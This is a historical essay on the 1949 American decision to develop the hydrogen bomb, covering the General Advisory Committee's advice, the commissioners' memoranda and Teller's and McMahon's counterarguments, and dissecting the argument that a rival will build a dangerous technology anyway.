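# The hydrogen bomb decision and the argument that someone else will build it anyway

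## What was the "Super", and who had to decide about it?

In the autumn of 1949 the United States government had to decide whether to build the hydrogen bomb, a weapon hundreds of times more powerful than the atomic bombs it already had. Insiders in the nuclear programme called it the Super. The scientists who formally advised the programme opposed an all-out effort to make one. Supporters of the bomb replied that the Soviet Union would build it whatever America did, and in January 1950 President Harry Truman ordered the work to go ahead. People have since made the same argument about other weapons and about artificial intelligence. The 1949 dispute is a good case for examining that argument because the participants wrote down their reasons and the government has released many of the papers.

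The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member civilian body, had run the American nuclear programme since 1947. In November 1949 Truman received a memorandum, *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman*, in which David Lilienthal (1949) asked on the commission's behalf whether the country should now develop a bomb that could "obliterate an area of 100 or more square miles". The commissioners gave this bomb, the Super, a better than even chance of working and thought it would take at least three years to develop.

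### Why the Super had no upper limit

Fission and fusion bombs both draw their energy from atomic nuclei. A fission bomb splits heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium, and each split releases neutrons that split more nuclei in a chain reaction. In fusion, light nuclei join to make heavier ones, as they do in the sun. The Super's fuel was to be deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that makes up about one part in five thousand of ordinary hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other, so deuterium fuses only at extremely high temperatures. The only man-made source of such heat was an exploding fission bomb, which the commissioners told Truman to think of as a match.

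Too much uranium or plutonium in one place starts a chain reaction by itself, so designers can pack only so much into a single weapon. Deuterium has no such threshold, and it was cheap. If it would burn at all, adding more would make a bigger explosion. The General Advisory Committee (1949), the AEC's panel of scientific advisers, saw no limit to the bomb's power except the means of delivery. The committee estimated that a bomb an aircraft could carry would have some hundreds of times the power of existing bombs, and it named no ceiling for one delivered by ship.

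There was a catch, which was tritium. This still heavier form of hydrogen ignites more easily than deuterium, and the committee thought a Super would almost certainly need some as kindling. Tritium had to come from nuclear reactors, using neutrons that could otherwise make plutonium, so a Super programme would cost the country some of its ordinary atomic bombs. Nor could anyone settle by laboratory experiment whether the design would work. Only a full test could do that. (The design that both sides had in mind in 1949, later called the classical Super, turned out to be unworkable.)

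### Seven years at low priority

The idea was older than the atomic bomb. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) recounts that Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist, and Enrico Fermi, already a Nobel laureate, discussed it over lunch early in 1942. When the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos opened in 1943, a small group under Teller began working on it. But the fission bomb proved much harder to build than anyone had expected, and Hans Bethe, who had led the laboratory's theorists, recalled in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (1982) that it had to take priority over everything else. By February 1944, deuterium also seemed likely to lose heat too quickly to ignite. Teller still spent most of the last year of the war on the Super while his colleagues finished the bombs that were dropped on Japan.

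During the war none of the Los Alamos scientists objected on moral grounds. As late as June 1945 four physicists who advised the Secretary of War, including Fermi and the Los Alamos director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended giving the Super as high a priority as the war allowed. By late September, after the bombing of Hiroshima, the same four advised against developing it. Arthur Compton, one of the four, explained that they would "prefer defeat in war to a victory" won through the human disaster that using the weapon would cause. He suggested reconsidering in ten years, when there might be an international government able to make it safe.

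The opposition lasted about as long as the hope of international control of atomic energy, and talks with the Soviet Union on that failed late in 1946. A few months later the new AEC decided to take the next steps towards a Super, partly at the urging of Fermi, who, like Compton, had changed sides. Galison and Bernstein rightly emphasize these reversals, because the story of two fixed camps, one for the bomb and one against, comes largely from testimony that people gave in 1954, after the quarrel had turned bitter.

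The 1947 decision did little to speed up work on the Super. Teller later counted three senior physicists who worked on it between 1947 and 1949: one for eight months, one for one month, and Teller himself for about two. J. Carson Mark wrote *A Short Account of Los Alamos Theoretical Work on Thermonuclear Weapons, 1946-1950* (1974) partly to correct the impression that the laboratory had neglected the subject, and he described steady theoretical work throughout. Yet by Mark's own figures, this work was a side project. Los Alamos had eight theorists at the end of 1946, three of whom worked mainly on fusion, and about two of its roughly fifty experimental and engineering groups worked mainly on it.

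Several things held the work back. Most of the wartime staff had gone home to their universities. Bethe stressed that the calculations were beyond any computer of the time. The country had only about nine atomic bombs in the spring of 1946, so building more and better fission weapons came first. The armed forces had not asked for a Super. Even Teller had lost hope of a vigorous effort. On 23 August 1949, he listed subjects for a coming meeting on weapons and put the hydrogen bomb last.

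### The Soviet test

Six days later, on 29 August, the Soviet Union secretly exploded its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. William Burr (2009), who edited the declassified American records, describes how the United States found out. On 3 September a US Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska brought back radioactive dust on its filters. The dust set off the American detection system's 112th alarm, and natural events had caused the other 111. Laboratories in the United States and Britain checked the samples, and on 23 September Truman told the public about the explosion.

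In the statement reproduced by the Truman Library (1949), Truman said his government had always taken this possibility into account. This was broadly true. Many physicists had expected the Soviets to need about five years after Hiroshima, and they took four. But the CIA's analysts thought the most probable date was mid-1953, and they repeated that estimate on 20 September, three weeks after the Soviet test. Under Secretary of State James Webb told the Cabinet that "we are in a straight race with the Russians".

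The test was weak evidence about a Soviet *hydrogen* bomb. It showed that Soviet physicists could make a fission bomb, with help from spies that Burr estimates saved them a year or two. It also showed that American forecasts of Soviet progress could be wrong by years, and people at Los Alamos drew that lesson at once. John Manley, the laboratory's associate director, told the staff in October that "our state of ignorance of their efforts is so nearly complete" that they should stop assuming any Soviet timetable. His point was fair, but such ignorance gave no reason to believe any particular forecast, including that a Soviet Super was on its way.

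### Who had a say

Within two weeks of Truman's announcement, Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, proposed a crash programme, meaning an all-out effort with priority over other work. In a memorandum to the other commissioners on 5 October, he called for a commitment of money and talent comparable, if necessary, to the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. He also made sure that the memorandum reached Congress and the White House.

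The AEC normally decided on new types of weapon itself, after consulting the Department of Defense. This time, Lilienthal and the other commissioners told Truman they thought it their duty to put the choice to him because the Super could be so destructive. They disagreed about what to recommend. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth advised against developing the Super at that time. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first, and to develop the bomb if that failed and the military agreed.

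The General Advisory Committee (GAC) gave the AEC technical advice. *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952) quotes the law that set it up, which called for nine members to advise on "scientific and technical matters". Oppenheimer was its chairman in 1949, and its members included Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics, and James Conant, the president of Harvard. The committee met at the end of October and opposed a crash programme, for reasons that went well beyond the scientific and technical.

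Congress had its own body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. According to Power Magazine, it had eighteen members, nine from each house, and was legally required to make continuing studies of the AEC's work. In practice, it had often pressed for larger weapons programmes than Truman was willing to fund. In late September 1949 its agenda listed twenty-three ways to improve the nuclear arsenal, including an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb. Its chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, firmly supported the Super. The commissioners cited the committee as a reason for haste, because it seemed likely to act within weeks and they wanted the president to speak before leaks and rumours shaped the public argument.

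The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, took up the subject late. When their chairman, General Omar Bradley, appeared before the GAC, Lilienthal noted in his diary that the officers' eyes lit up at the prospect of a Super, but that Bradley called its chief value "psychological". The officers do not seem to have agreed on what they would aim the weapon at.

The decision was Truman's, and he had probably never had to consider the Super seriously before September 1949. The public took no part. Secrecy rules kept even many nuclear physicists from discussing it, so the debate was confined to a small group of scientists, officials, military officers and members of Congress, many of whom had known each other since the war.

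### Teller's letter and the three claims

Teller had made the central argument four years earlier, in a letter to Fermi dated 31 October 1945. Fermi, as one of Compton's four, had just advised against the Super. Teller argued that other nations could plan their research to reach the hydrogen bomb and the atomic bomb at about the same time. He thought that the United States could have a Super in five years and ought to build it, and he called moral opposition "a fallacy". In the passage that Galison and Bernstein quote at the start of their study, Teller wrote that if the bomb is possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that the most anyone could do was "to retard its completion by some years".

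The *inevitability argument* is that someone will build a dangerous technology anyway, so one may, or even should, build it oneself. It combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The *rival claim* is that a competitor will build the technology whatever we do. For this to be true, the rival must be able to build the weapon and must want it regardless of what we choose. All five AEC commissioners accepted that the Soviets "probably can develop a bomb" in about the time America would need, and three of them still advised against developing one. Washington had very little evidence about whether the Soviets would want the bomb regardless, and some Americans behaved as if the Soviet choice did depend on theirs. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had decided not to print speculation about hydrogen bombs, for fear of encouraging the Soviets to start. Teller's own wording also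 leaves room for doubt. If restraint could delay the bomb "by some years", it would achieve something, and how much depends on what governments do with the time, which is why Compton had wanted ten years.

The *replacement claim* is that if one person or firm refuses the work, another will do it and the result will be the same. Teller's "our powers" can also be read this way, since he was writing to a fellow physicist, not a government. Rabi came close to making the claim at the GAC meeting in October 1949 when, according to Lilienthal's notes, he said that the decision to go ahead would come and the only question was who would join in. But the supporters of the Super did not act as though physicists were interchangeable. Teller travelled to Ithaca, New York, to recruit Bethe, and was distressed when Bethe declined. The AEC, for its part, warned Truman that an all-out programme would need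 the support of the scientific community and might not get it.

The last is the *better-us-first claim*, that the outcome is better if we have the technology first, or at least as soon as the rival. This is a judgement about consequences, whereas the rival claim is a forecast. Compton, after changing sides, held that the Super "should first be in our hands". Teller warned in October 1949 that if the Russians demonstrated a Super before America had one, "our situation will be hopeless". The 1945 letter contains a milder version, that building the bomb would show the world the danger it faced and so give international control a firmer basis.

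Several people in 1949 accepted one of these claims and rejected another. Smyth thought the military advantage of Supers to America doubtful "even if the Russians do develop them". He was granting the rival claim for the sake of argument and disputing the better-us-first claim. Fermi opposed the Super that October but reluctantly concluded that America would have to build it if the Soviets did. Proof that the Soviets had started work would have largely settled the matter for Fermi, but on Smyth's reasoning the military value of an American Super would still have been in doubt.

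## What did the General Advisory Committee advise in October 1949?

The General Advisory Committee met on 28–30 October 1949, and all eight members present advised against an all-out effort to build the Super. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon outright, and two wanted it to do so if the Soviet Union did too. Days earlier, several members, including the chairman, had leaned toward an all-out effort.

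### Where the advisers stood beforehand

On 21 October Sumner Pike, the AEC's acting chairman, sent Oppenheimer a list of questions for the meeting. Galison and Bernstein report that Pike asked whether the country should concentrate on making more fission bombs or pursue a Super that would compete with them for neutrons. He also asked whether the United States would use a Super if it had one, and whether one would be worth two existing bombs, or five, or fifty.

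On the same day Oppenheimer wrote to Conant, complaining that Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the Nobel laureate who ran Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory, were "promoters". He was not sure that "the miserable thing" would work, or that it could be delivered except by ox cart. But he also wrote that "it would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", and that they had always known it had to be done. He was alarmed that the United States might commit itself to the Super "as the way to save the country and the peace".

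Nine days later Oppenheimer signed a statement that a Super "should never be produced". The letter is compatible with much of what the committee went on to write, since a person can oppose a crash programme and still favour exploring a weapon, but it is not compatible with that statement. Oppenheimer later put the change down to Conant, who had written to him early in October that the bomb would be built "over my dead body", and who argued that a firm stand would win the approval of churches and other groups. In a 1957 interview Oppenheimer suggested that going along with Conant had been a mistake.

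He had changed his mind before, and so had Fermi. The table shows their views and Conant's from 1944 onwards, using the letters and minutes that Galison and Bernstein collected. It includes the booster, an ordinary atomic bomb with a little deuterium and tritium at its core to strengthen the blast, because the advisers saw the booster as a step towards the Super.

| When | Oppenheimer | Fermi | Conant |
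|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1944 | Wants prompt, vigorous work after the war | Recommends peacetime work | Uneasy; hopes the prospect will push leaders towards international control |
| May–June 1945 | Recommends high priority | Recommends high priority | Wants all-out research and, equally urgently, an international commission |
| September 1945 | Against | Against | Not on the panel that reported |
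| Early 1947 | Objects, then goes along | Urges the work | Goes along, with doubts |
| June 1948 | Proposes faster work on the booster | Thinks it unwise to remain ignorant | Objects to the booster |
| 21–29 October 1949 | Thinks it folly to oppose exploration | Thinks one must explore it and do it | Flatly against |
| 30 October 1949 | Never build it | Seek a joint pledge | Never build it |

Most of the committee's earlier changes of position responded to events, but the last is harder to explain. The atomic test had just made the Soviet Union look more capable, yet the advisers became less willing to build the hydrogen bomb. Galison and Bernstein reasonably complain that the members never explained how they could support slow work for more than two years and then reject the weapon just as others demanded speed. Conant at least had a reason that fits the timing. He wanted larger conventional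 forces in Europe and feared that Washington would treat the Super as a substitute.

The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden and sent his views in a letter dated 14 October, which he prints in full in *A Chemist in the White House*. He deplored the prospect of a huge effort but had "been unable to come to the conclusion that we should not" make one. He would need to hear good arguments before he had the courage to recommend against it. In his memoir he explains that he favoured the programme because the Soviet Union was certain to have one. The letter is more tentative. In it he asked whether the country was in a race and might already be behind, said that the possibility worried people at Berkeley, and left the question open.

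Oppenheimer apparently never presented Seaborg's letter at the meeting. It would probably have made little difference, and Seaborg later suspected that he might have sided with Fermi and Rabi if he had been there.

The members were still divided on Saturday afternoon. According to Lilienthal's diary, Conant opposed the bomb "on moral grounds" and Hartley Rowe, an engineer who had worked at Los Alamos, agreed, saying "We built one Frankenstein." Oliver Buckley, the director of Bell Laboratories, saw no moral difference between one weapon and another several times as big. Conant replied that there were grades of morality. Fermi thought they had to develop the weapon and could still ask afterwards whether to use it. Rabi completely disagreed with Conant. By Sunday nobody was willing to endorse a crash programme.

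### What the report recommended

In the first part of its report, the General Advisory Committee said it was dissatisfied with how much uranium and plutonium the AEC was producing for bombs. It wanted urgent studies of new plants and low-grade ores, and it warned against dismissing projects merely because they were expensive. It also wanted more effort on atomic weapons for tactical (battlefield) use.

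The members then asked for new facilities to produce spare neutrons, which could make plutonium, other reactor products and tritium for boosters. The same neutrons could make tritium for a Super, which the committee listed among the possible purposes. The majority therefore wanted the AEC and its contractors to understand that these reactors were not a step towards the Super. But this was only a statement of intent, and the reactors would make it easier for the United States to build a Super if it later decided to.

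The second part dealt with the engineering of the Super. The committee thought many tests might be needed to find a design that worked or to establish that none did. It still gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. The members were therefore advising against a project they thought would probably succeed. Oppenheimer insisted in the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Classified Testimony of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954) that the objection was "that we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made".

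The committee could not tell whether the Super would do more damage per dollar than fission bombs, and it saw no chance that a *small* Super would be economical. The majority put the Super's energy at 100 to 1,000 times that of an atomic bomb, but the area it would damage at only 20 to 100 times. These figures fit the usual rule for blast, that the area destroyed grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the energy, so a thousand times the energy destroys about a hundred times the area. Dividing the same energy among many smaller bombs would destroy a larger area.

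Because the hydrogen bomb made sense only at enormous size, it was a weapon for destroying cities. The members concluded that nobody could use it on military targets alone, and that it went much further than the atomic bomb in "the policy of exterminating civilian populations".

In the third part of the report, the committee members all hoped that the world could avoid these weapons "by one means or another", were reluctant to see the United States take the initiative, and thought it wrong "at the present moment" to commit the country to an all-out effort. They asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement covering the scale of destruction the bomb would cause and its lack of any known civilian use, but not the role of tritium.

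### The two annexes

Conant, Oppenheimer, Rowe and Buckley signed the majority annex with Caltech president Lee DuBridge and metallurgist Cyril Smith. The six wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop the bomb because they believed its dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". They warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide" because its power had no inherent limit, and that the radioactivity from even a few explosions could have global effects. They also thought that owning it would damage America's standing, because reasonable people everywhere would see it as an intolerable threat.

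It is not entirely clear whether they meant the commitment to be permanent. They wrote that a Super "should never be produced", and in the next sentence that mankind would be better off without a demonstration "until the present climate of world opinion changes". Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reproduces an exchange from 1954 in which Oppenheimer said the members had told the AEC that their opposition could not be permanent. Under further questioning he conceded that the annex opposed the programme itself, not just a crash version of it.

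Fermi and Rabi used harsher language but proposed a milder policy. They wrote that the weapon's existence was a danger to humanity and that it was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They argued that using it could not bring a desirable peace because the hatred it caused would last for generations. They wanted the president to tell the world that starting such a programme was wrong "on fundamental ethical principles", and at the same time to invite other nations to join a solemn pledge not to develop or build the weapon.

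Fermi and Rabi argued that the pledge needed no inspectors. No country could be confident that a Super worked without testing it, and they thought it "highly probable" that America could detect another power's test. The United States would therefore probably discover a violation, and it would still have its atomic bombs. They offered no evidence on whether Moscow would have signed the pledge and kept it.

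Fermi and Rabi's position also had a gap, because their annex does not say what America should do if the Soviets refused to renounce the weapon. The third part of the report records that some members wanted the American commitment not to develop it to depend on the Soviet response. But if the weapon is evil in any light, a Soviet refusal does not make it less evil. Galison and Bernstein infer that Fermi and Rabi thought a Soviet Super would make an American one necessary, whereas the majority thought renunciation safe in any case. The two groups did not argue the point with each other.

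### The answers to the rival claim

The majority gave two sentences to the argument that the Russians might succeed in building a Super. They replied that an American programme "will not prove a deterrent to them". Supporters of the bomb could readily accept this forecast, since they too believed that Moscow would press on regardless. It removes only one reason for building the bomb, the hope of deterring the Soviets from trying.

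The next sentence makes a much stronger argument, that if the Soviets used a Super against America, reprisals with its large stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective". Fermi and Rabi made the same point. The argument does not depend on whether the Soviets build the weapon. It challenges the better-us-first claim by holding that an American Super would add little even if the Soviets had one. It does depend on how much damage the existing bombs could do, which the government could at least estimate, and on whether fear of that damage would restrain Moscow. The moral objection does not depend on a Soviet programme either, since slaughtering civilians with a Super would be no better if the other side had one.

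The majority saw "a unique opportunity of providing by example some limitations on the totality of war", but that hope depended heavily on how others responded. They may have been thinking of world opinion as much as of Stalin, and American restraint could have improved the country's reputation whatever Moscow did. But restraint could limit Soviet weapons only if Soviet leaders reacted to it. Expecting them to do so fits poorly with the reply about deterrence, unless Moscow would copy whichever choice America made.

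Oppenheimer seems to have believed that American restraint might keep the Soviets from building the hydrogen bomb. Luis Alvarez, a Berkeley physicist who wanted America to build the bomb, had lunch with him during the meeting. Alvarez testified that Oppenheimer said the Soviets would build it if America did, but not otherwise. Oppenheimer's own testimony in 1954 was more guarded. He said he had thought the Soviet atomic effort "quite imitative", expected the same of any work on fusion, and concluded that America "should not set the pace". By 1954 he thought America probably could not have stopped the Soviets.

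The committee confirmed its advice in December, and the majority endorsed a memorandum by John Manley, the committee's secretary, arguing that American development would inevitably help the Soviets. This argument directly challenged the claim that the Soviets would build the bomb anyway, and including it would have made the October annex more persuasive. It would still have needed evidence, and Manley himself had told Los Alamos in October how little Americans knew of Soviet work.

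The majority also thought it "by no means certain that the Russians will produce one within a decade". The AEC did not share the committee's confidence in this forecast.

### What the commissioners told Truman

On 9 November the five commissioners told the president in a memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), that the Soviets could probably build the bomb about as quickly as America, and that keeping pace with a determined Soviet effort "would require vigorous action now". Lilienthal, Pike and Henry Smyth, who advised against development, therefore knowingly accepted the risk that the Soviets would build it first.

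The facts that all five commissioners accepted gave them some support. By 1956, Supers might not greatly increase the area that the United States could destroy in retaliation, compared with making more fission bombs. The United States might be the more vulnerable country, because ships could bring bombs of unlimited size to its coasts. The commissioners also believed, as Fermi and Rabi did, that the United States would be able to detect the first Soviet test.

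Lilienthal argued that the Super would add nothing to the country's strength and would persuade much of the world that America was "resigned to war". He also thought Americans already overvalued atomic weapons as a cheap answer to their security problems. Smyth wanted to combine a refusal to build the Super with new negotiations, and to review the decision early if they failed. He did not want to tie the decision to any particular Soviet act, and he pointed out that a decision not to build was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

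Gordon Dean objected that a public renunciation would "grant to the USSR a potential monopoly". He thought it might shake Western Europe's confidence and would have no good effect on the Kremlin. The committee had compared the damage each side could do in a war but had not dealt with what allies might feel or do before one. Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted secret talks with Moscow first. If these failed or could not start soon, they would go ahead with the bomb, provided the military agreed, and announce the decision. When he sent his own advice, Strauss (1949) explained in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that he had been on the Pacific coast while his colleagues drafted the memorandum.

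At about this time Strauss asked Smyth three questions in writing, which Galison and Bernstein found in Strauss's papers. Smyth answered "yes" when asked whether a Super was within Soviet capabilities, and "yes" again when asked whether it was reasonable to assume that the Soviets *might* undertake one. The third question was whether America could afford not to have such a weapon. Smyth wrote "I don't know" and asked in return whether the country could afford "the international situation for which we are in part responsible".

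## How did Teller and his allies answer the committee?

Teller and his allies began making their case three weeks before the General Advisory Committee met. They argued that the Soviet Union could build a Super and had every reason to want one, and that the United States would be in mortal danger if the Soviets built one first. They found weaknesses in the committee's advice, especially on verification and surprise attack. But they cited no direct evidence that the Soviets had a hydrogen bomb programme.

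### The campaign

Much of the early pressure came from Berkeley. According to Galison and Bernstein, Lawrence had paid little or no attention to the Super until early October 1949, when the chemist Wendell Latimer persuaded him that it was the right response to the Soviet atomic test. Alvarez had reached the same conclusion. On 7 October they visited Los Alamos, where Teller and others said the bomb had a good chance of working if there was plenty of tritium. Lawrence and Alvarez planned a large heavy-water reactor to help produce the tritium, and went on to Washington to win support.

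On 10 October the two physicists had lunch with Senator McMahon. They told him they feared that Russia was giving the Super "top priority" and might already be ahead, and that for the first time in their experience they were afraid of America losing a war. A week later McMahon warned the AEC that there was "reason to fear" the Soviets had assigned the Super "top priority". He was repeating the physicists' guess about what Moscow would do, though his warning reads like intelligence.

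Lilienthal was the only commissioner who resisted them. Alvarez remembered him turning his chair round, looking out of the window and declining to discuss the matter. By Alvarez's account, Rabi was friendlier, saying it was good to see "the first team back in", and DuBridge had no objections. Both came out against the Super before the end of the month. Alvarez may have read too much into their welcome, because they could have wanted the reactor without wanting the bomb. The committee did ask for more neutrons in its report.

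The committee's advice dampened enthusiasm at Los Alamos. On 9 November Teller complained to the mathematician John von Neumann of "mysterious actions in the GAC and even higher places", and said he was most disturbed that Fermi apparently found the advice reasonable. He also went to see Senator McMahon. Decades later, in *President Truman's decision and other scientists' views on this*, he recalled McMahon saying of the committee's report, "It makes me sick." The AEC told Truman, in a paper reproduced in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that several scientists had "become missionaries for the project". Rabi later accused them of defying the rules by lobbying. Galison and Bernstein note in their defence that Oppenheimer was lobbying too, and had official channels that the others lacked.

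### What they knew about a Soviet Super

Senior officials received three arguments for the bomb within five days in late November. McMahon's letter of 21 November, *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, was, he said, easily the longest he had ever sent the president. On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) gave Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson a short memorandum in favour of the bomb. Strauss wrote to Truman on 25 November. The table shows what each of them and the two Berkeley physicists asserted about the Soviets, and on what grounds.

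| Source | Assertion about a Soviet Super | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and Alvarez, 10 October | It has top priority, and the Soviets may be ahead | The physicist Pyotr Kapitza is an expert on the problems involved; Russia might struggle to match America in ordinary bombs |
| McMahon, 21 November | Stalin may own one within three years, two or even less | Kapitza; German scientists in Russia who know heavy-water reactors; crowded American cities as targets; Soviet prestige |
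| Joint Chiefs, 23 November | It "may" be within Soviet capability | "Available information", which they did not describe |
| Strauss, 25 November | It is within Soviet competence, and a project begun years ago may be well along | Recent Soviet achievements; the principle was known to them |

All the stated grounds concern what the Soviets could do or had reason to want. Nobody named a laboratory, an order from Stalin or a purchase of materials that pointed to work on a hydrogen bomb. Strauss had good reason to say that the Soviets knew the principle, though knowing it is far from building a bomb. Time's *The Work of Many Men* retells the physicist George Gamow's story of speaking at a Soviet scientific meeting in 1932 about the idea that nuclear reactions power the sun, which interested a senior Communist official, Nikolai Bukharin.

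The Joint Chiefs drew the least supported conclusion. They were unsure whether the Soviets *could* build a Super, yet they concluded, without giving an argument, that an American decision to abstain "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere". This is the rival claim stated without qualification. McMahon may not have fully believed it himself, because he favoured a policy that made sense only if a Soviet Super could be stopped. In mid-November John Manley, the committee's secretary, noted in his diary that the senator wanted some kind of ultimatum, under which America might attack the Soviets if they tried to develop the bomb.

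McMahon was more persuasive when he turned to the committee's forecast. He wrote that some of the Super's opponents had correctly predicted an early Soviet atomic bomb by reasoning from Soviet ability, and now "ignore the logic which led them to this correct conclusion" by suggesting that a Soviet Super might be a decade away. The criticism was fair, because the committee knew no more about Soviet work than McMahon did, and American intelligence had just misjudged the date of the first Soviet test by years.

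Given that ignorance, supporters could argue that they did not need to prove a Soviet programme existed. McMahon thought that catastrophe was "all but certain" if Russia got the Super first, and that if America did, "there exists a chance of saving ourselves". If he was right about those outcomes, even a modest chance of a Soviet programme would justify an American one. This is the best form of the argument, and it depends much less on the claim that a rival will build the bomb anyway than on the claim that it is better for America to get it first.

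The argument also assumes that American work would not make a Soviet bomb more likely or bring it sooner. Manley disputed this in December, in the memorandum that the committee's majority endorsed, and twelve physicists, including Bethe, did so publicly in February 1950, after Truman's decision. In their statement, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *The H-Bomb Crisis* (1950), they acknowledged that the Soviets might have been working on the bomb for some time. If so, they wrote, the Soviets would now redouble their efforts, and if not, the American decision "must have started the Russians on the same program". The physicists were guessing too, but if either guess was right, going ahead increased the danger that the bomb's supporters wanted to escape.

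### Would an American Super have helped?

Supporters feared what would happen if the Soviets built the hydrogen bomb first. Alvarez said in 1954, in testimony that Time printed, that his "overpowering reason" for supporting the bomb had been the thought of Americans waking up to pictures of a hydrogen explosion off the coast of Siberia. Harold Urey, the chemist who discovered deuterium, expected the Soviets to demand surrender if they alone had the bomb. In January 1950, Time quoted him as "very unhappy" to conclude that America should build it, but unwilling to "intentionally lose the armaments race". The Joint Chiefs called sole Soviet possession "intolerable".

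McMahon began by accusing the committee of contradicting itself. Its members said that the Super differed in kind from atomic bombs, yet they doubted its military worth and thought atomic bombs were an adequate reply to it. He asked why they had singled out the Super if it would accomplish no more than existing weapons. If it was a wholly new order of destruction, he argued, its military role must be decisive.

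The committee could answer that even a uniquely destructive weapon may add little military value if the other side has few targets that large and the existing arsenal can already destroy them. McMahon's own figures support this answer. He calculated that one Super would destroy 150 square miles, as much as about 23 fission bombs, or roughly one for every six or seven square miles. He put the area of Moscow at about 120 square miles and Leningrad at 110, so fewer than twenty fission bombs would cover either city. He also reported, without disputing it, the view that Russia had scarcely more than two or three targets of that size.

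In December, Lee DuBridge, who opposed the Super, compared it with atomic bombs. He argued that although a Super might devastate a hundred times the area that an atomic bomb could, thirty atomic bombs could probably deal with any realistic target. Each Super would use the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, plus tritium made with reactor time that could have produced four more, so building one would mean giving up eight atomic bombs. After allowing for the extra time and effort, he estimated that a Super would destroy only two or three times as much area for the same resources. Even so, this was a notable concession from an opponent that the Super had an advantage.

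McMahon had better military arguments than the one about contradiction. He argued that a Super could miss its target by ten miles and still serve its purpose, and that delivering one would probably be easier than delivering the equivalent number of atomic bombs. He also listed targets away from cities, such as oilfields, fleets and troops in the field. Strauss thought it might be "critically useful" against a large army, and he corrected the committee on fallout. The AEC had told Truman that perhaps ten Supers might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but its later studies put the number at many hundreds.

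McMahon also raised the possibility of a surprise attack. A country that dropped half a dozen Supers on its enemy's largest industrial areas would free hundreds of atomic bombs to strike air and naval bases at the same time. The victim might then have little left to retaliate with. When the committee said that atomic reprisals would be "comparably effective," it assumed without examination that enough American bombs and bombers would survive.

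Building American Supers would not have solved the problem, because an attack that destroyed the atomic bombs on an airfield would destroy any Supers there too. The obvious remedy was to protect the bombers. McMahon could still have replied that a few surviving Supers would do far more damage than a few surviving atomic bombs, and that Soviet leaders would know this.

Robert LeBaron, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon with the AEC, admitted to Manley in mid-November that military analysts had not thought deeply about how they might use a Super or what it would add to existing bombs. The Joint Chiefs wrote a week later that the Super "may act as a possible deterrent" and would give their plans more flexibility.

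### The moral objection

McMahon saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. He cited the bombing of Hamburg, Tokyo and Hiroshima, and asked what distinguished 1,000 square miles scorched by one Super from the same area destroyed by 143 atomic bombs. The question was awkward for advisers who had helped make the atomic bomb and still wanted more such bombs. Strauss pressed the same point by quoting the June 1945 report in which Oppenheimer and Fermi had recommended work on fusion weapons.

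DuBridge replied that nobody had to prove the atomic bomb moral and the Super immoral. If the atomic programme had already put America in a bad moral position, he argued, the country had reason to improve that position. His answer was sensible, because McMahon was comparing equal amounts of destruction, but the Super was supposed to let the United States cause more. An atomic bomb could also hit an airfield without destroying the city beside it, and the committee thought a small Super would be uneconomical.

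McMahon answered the charge of genocide by saying that America could warn the inhabitants of a city to leave before it dropped a Super. Such a warning fits badly with the military advantage he had described a few paragraphs earlier, which came from completing the attack within hours or days, before the enemy could adjust. The Joint Chiefs, in a fuller memorandum in January 1950, denied any intention "to destroy large cities per se" and said that the stigma of immorality belonged to whoever started a war. Their reply does not answer the committee's objection, which concerned the civilians the bomb would kill, whoever started the war.

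### Renunciation and the "paper pledge"

Strauss warned that if America alone renounced the Super, the Soviets could very easily end up as its only owners. He added that "a government of atheists is not likely to be dissuaded" on moral grounds. This is his weakest argument, because a government without religious scruples can still hold back out of self-interest. Fermi and Rabi had relied on detecting a test and on the threat of atomic retaliation, not on Soviet conscience. The objection has more force against the majority, which did hope that an American example would lead to limits on war.

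Strauss also doubted that the Kremlin would believe a public promise not to build the bomb. He thought that if the United States later changed its mind, others might take the reversal as a sign of hostile intent. Henry Smyth had argued that a decision not to build was easier to undo than a decision to build. That was technically true, but Strauss was right that a public promise would be harder to abandon than a quiet decision to wait.

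McMahon directed his sharpest criticism at the joint pledge proposed by Fermi and Rabi. Since 1946 the United States had insisted that only strict international control could make the world safe from atomic weapons. Now, he wrote, it would "depend upon a mere paper pledge" to control a worse weapon. He argued that a single atomic bomb made in secret might be enough to set off a Super, and that the tritium could come from dozens of small reactors that inspectors would struggle to find. He conceded that the blast of a full test could hardly go unnoticed, but he had heard that distant instruments would not register the products of fusion. He also saw little use in detecting a Soviet test if America was by then too far behind to catch up.

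The committee had a good answer on detection, because the Super needed an atomic bomb to ignite it and American aircraft had just caught the debris of one. The question about catching up was harder, because the AEC estimated that the United States would need at least three years to build a Super. The pledge was therefore safe only if atomic bombs could deter Moscow in the meantime, as Fermi and Rabi believed but McMahon did not.

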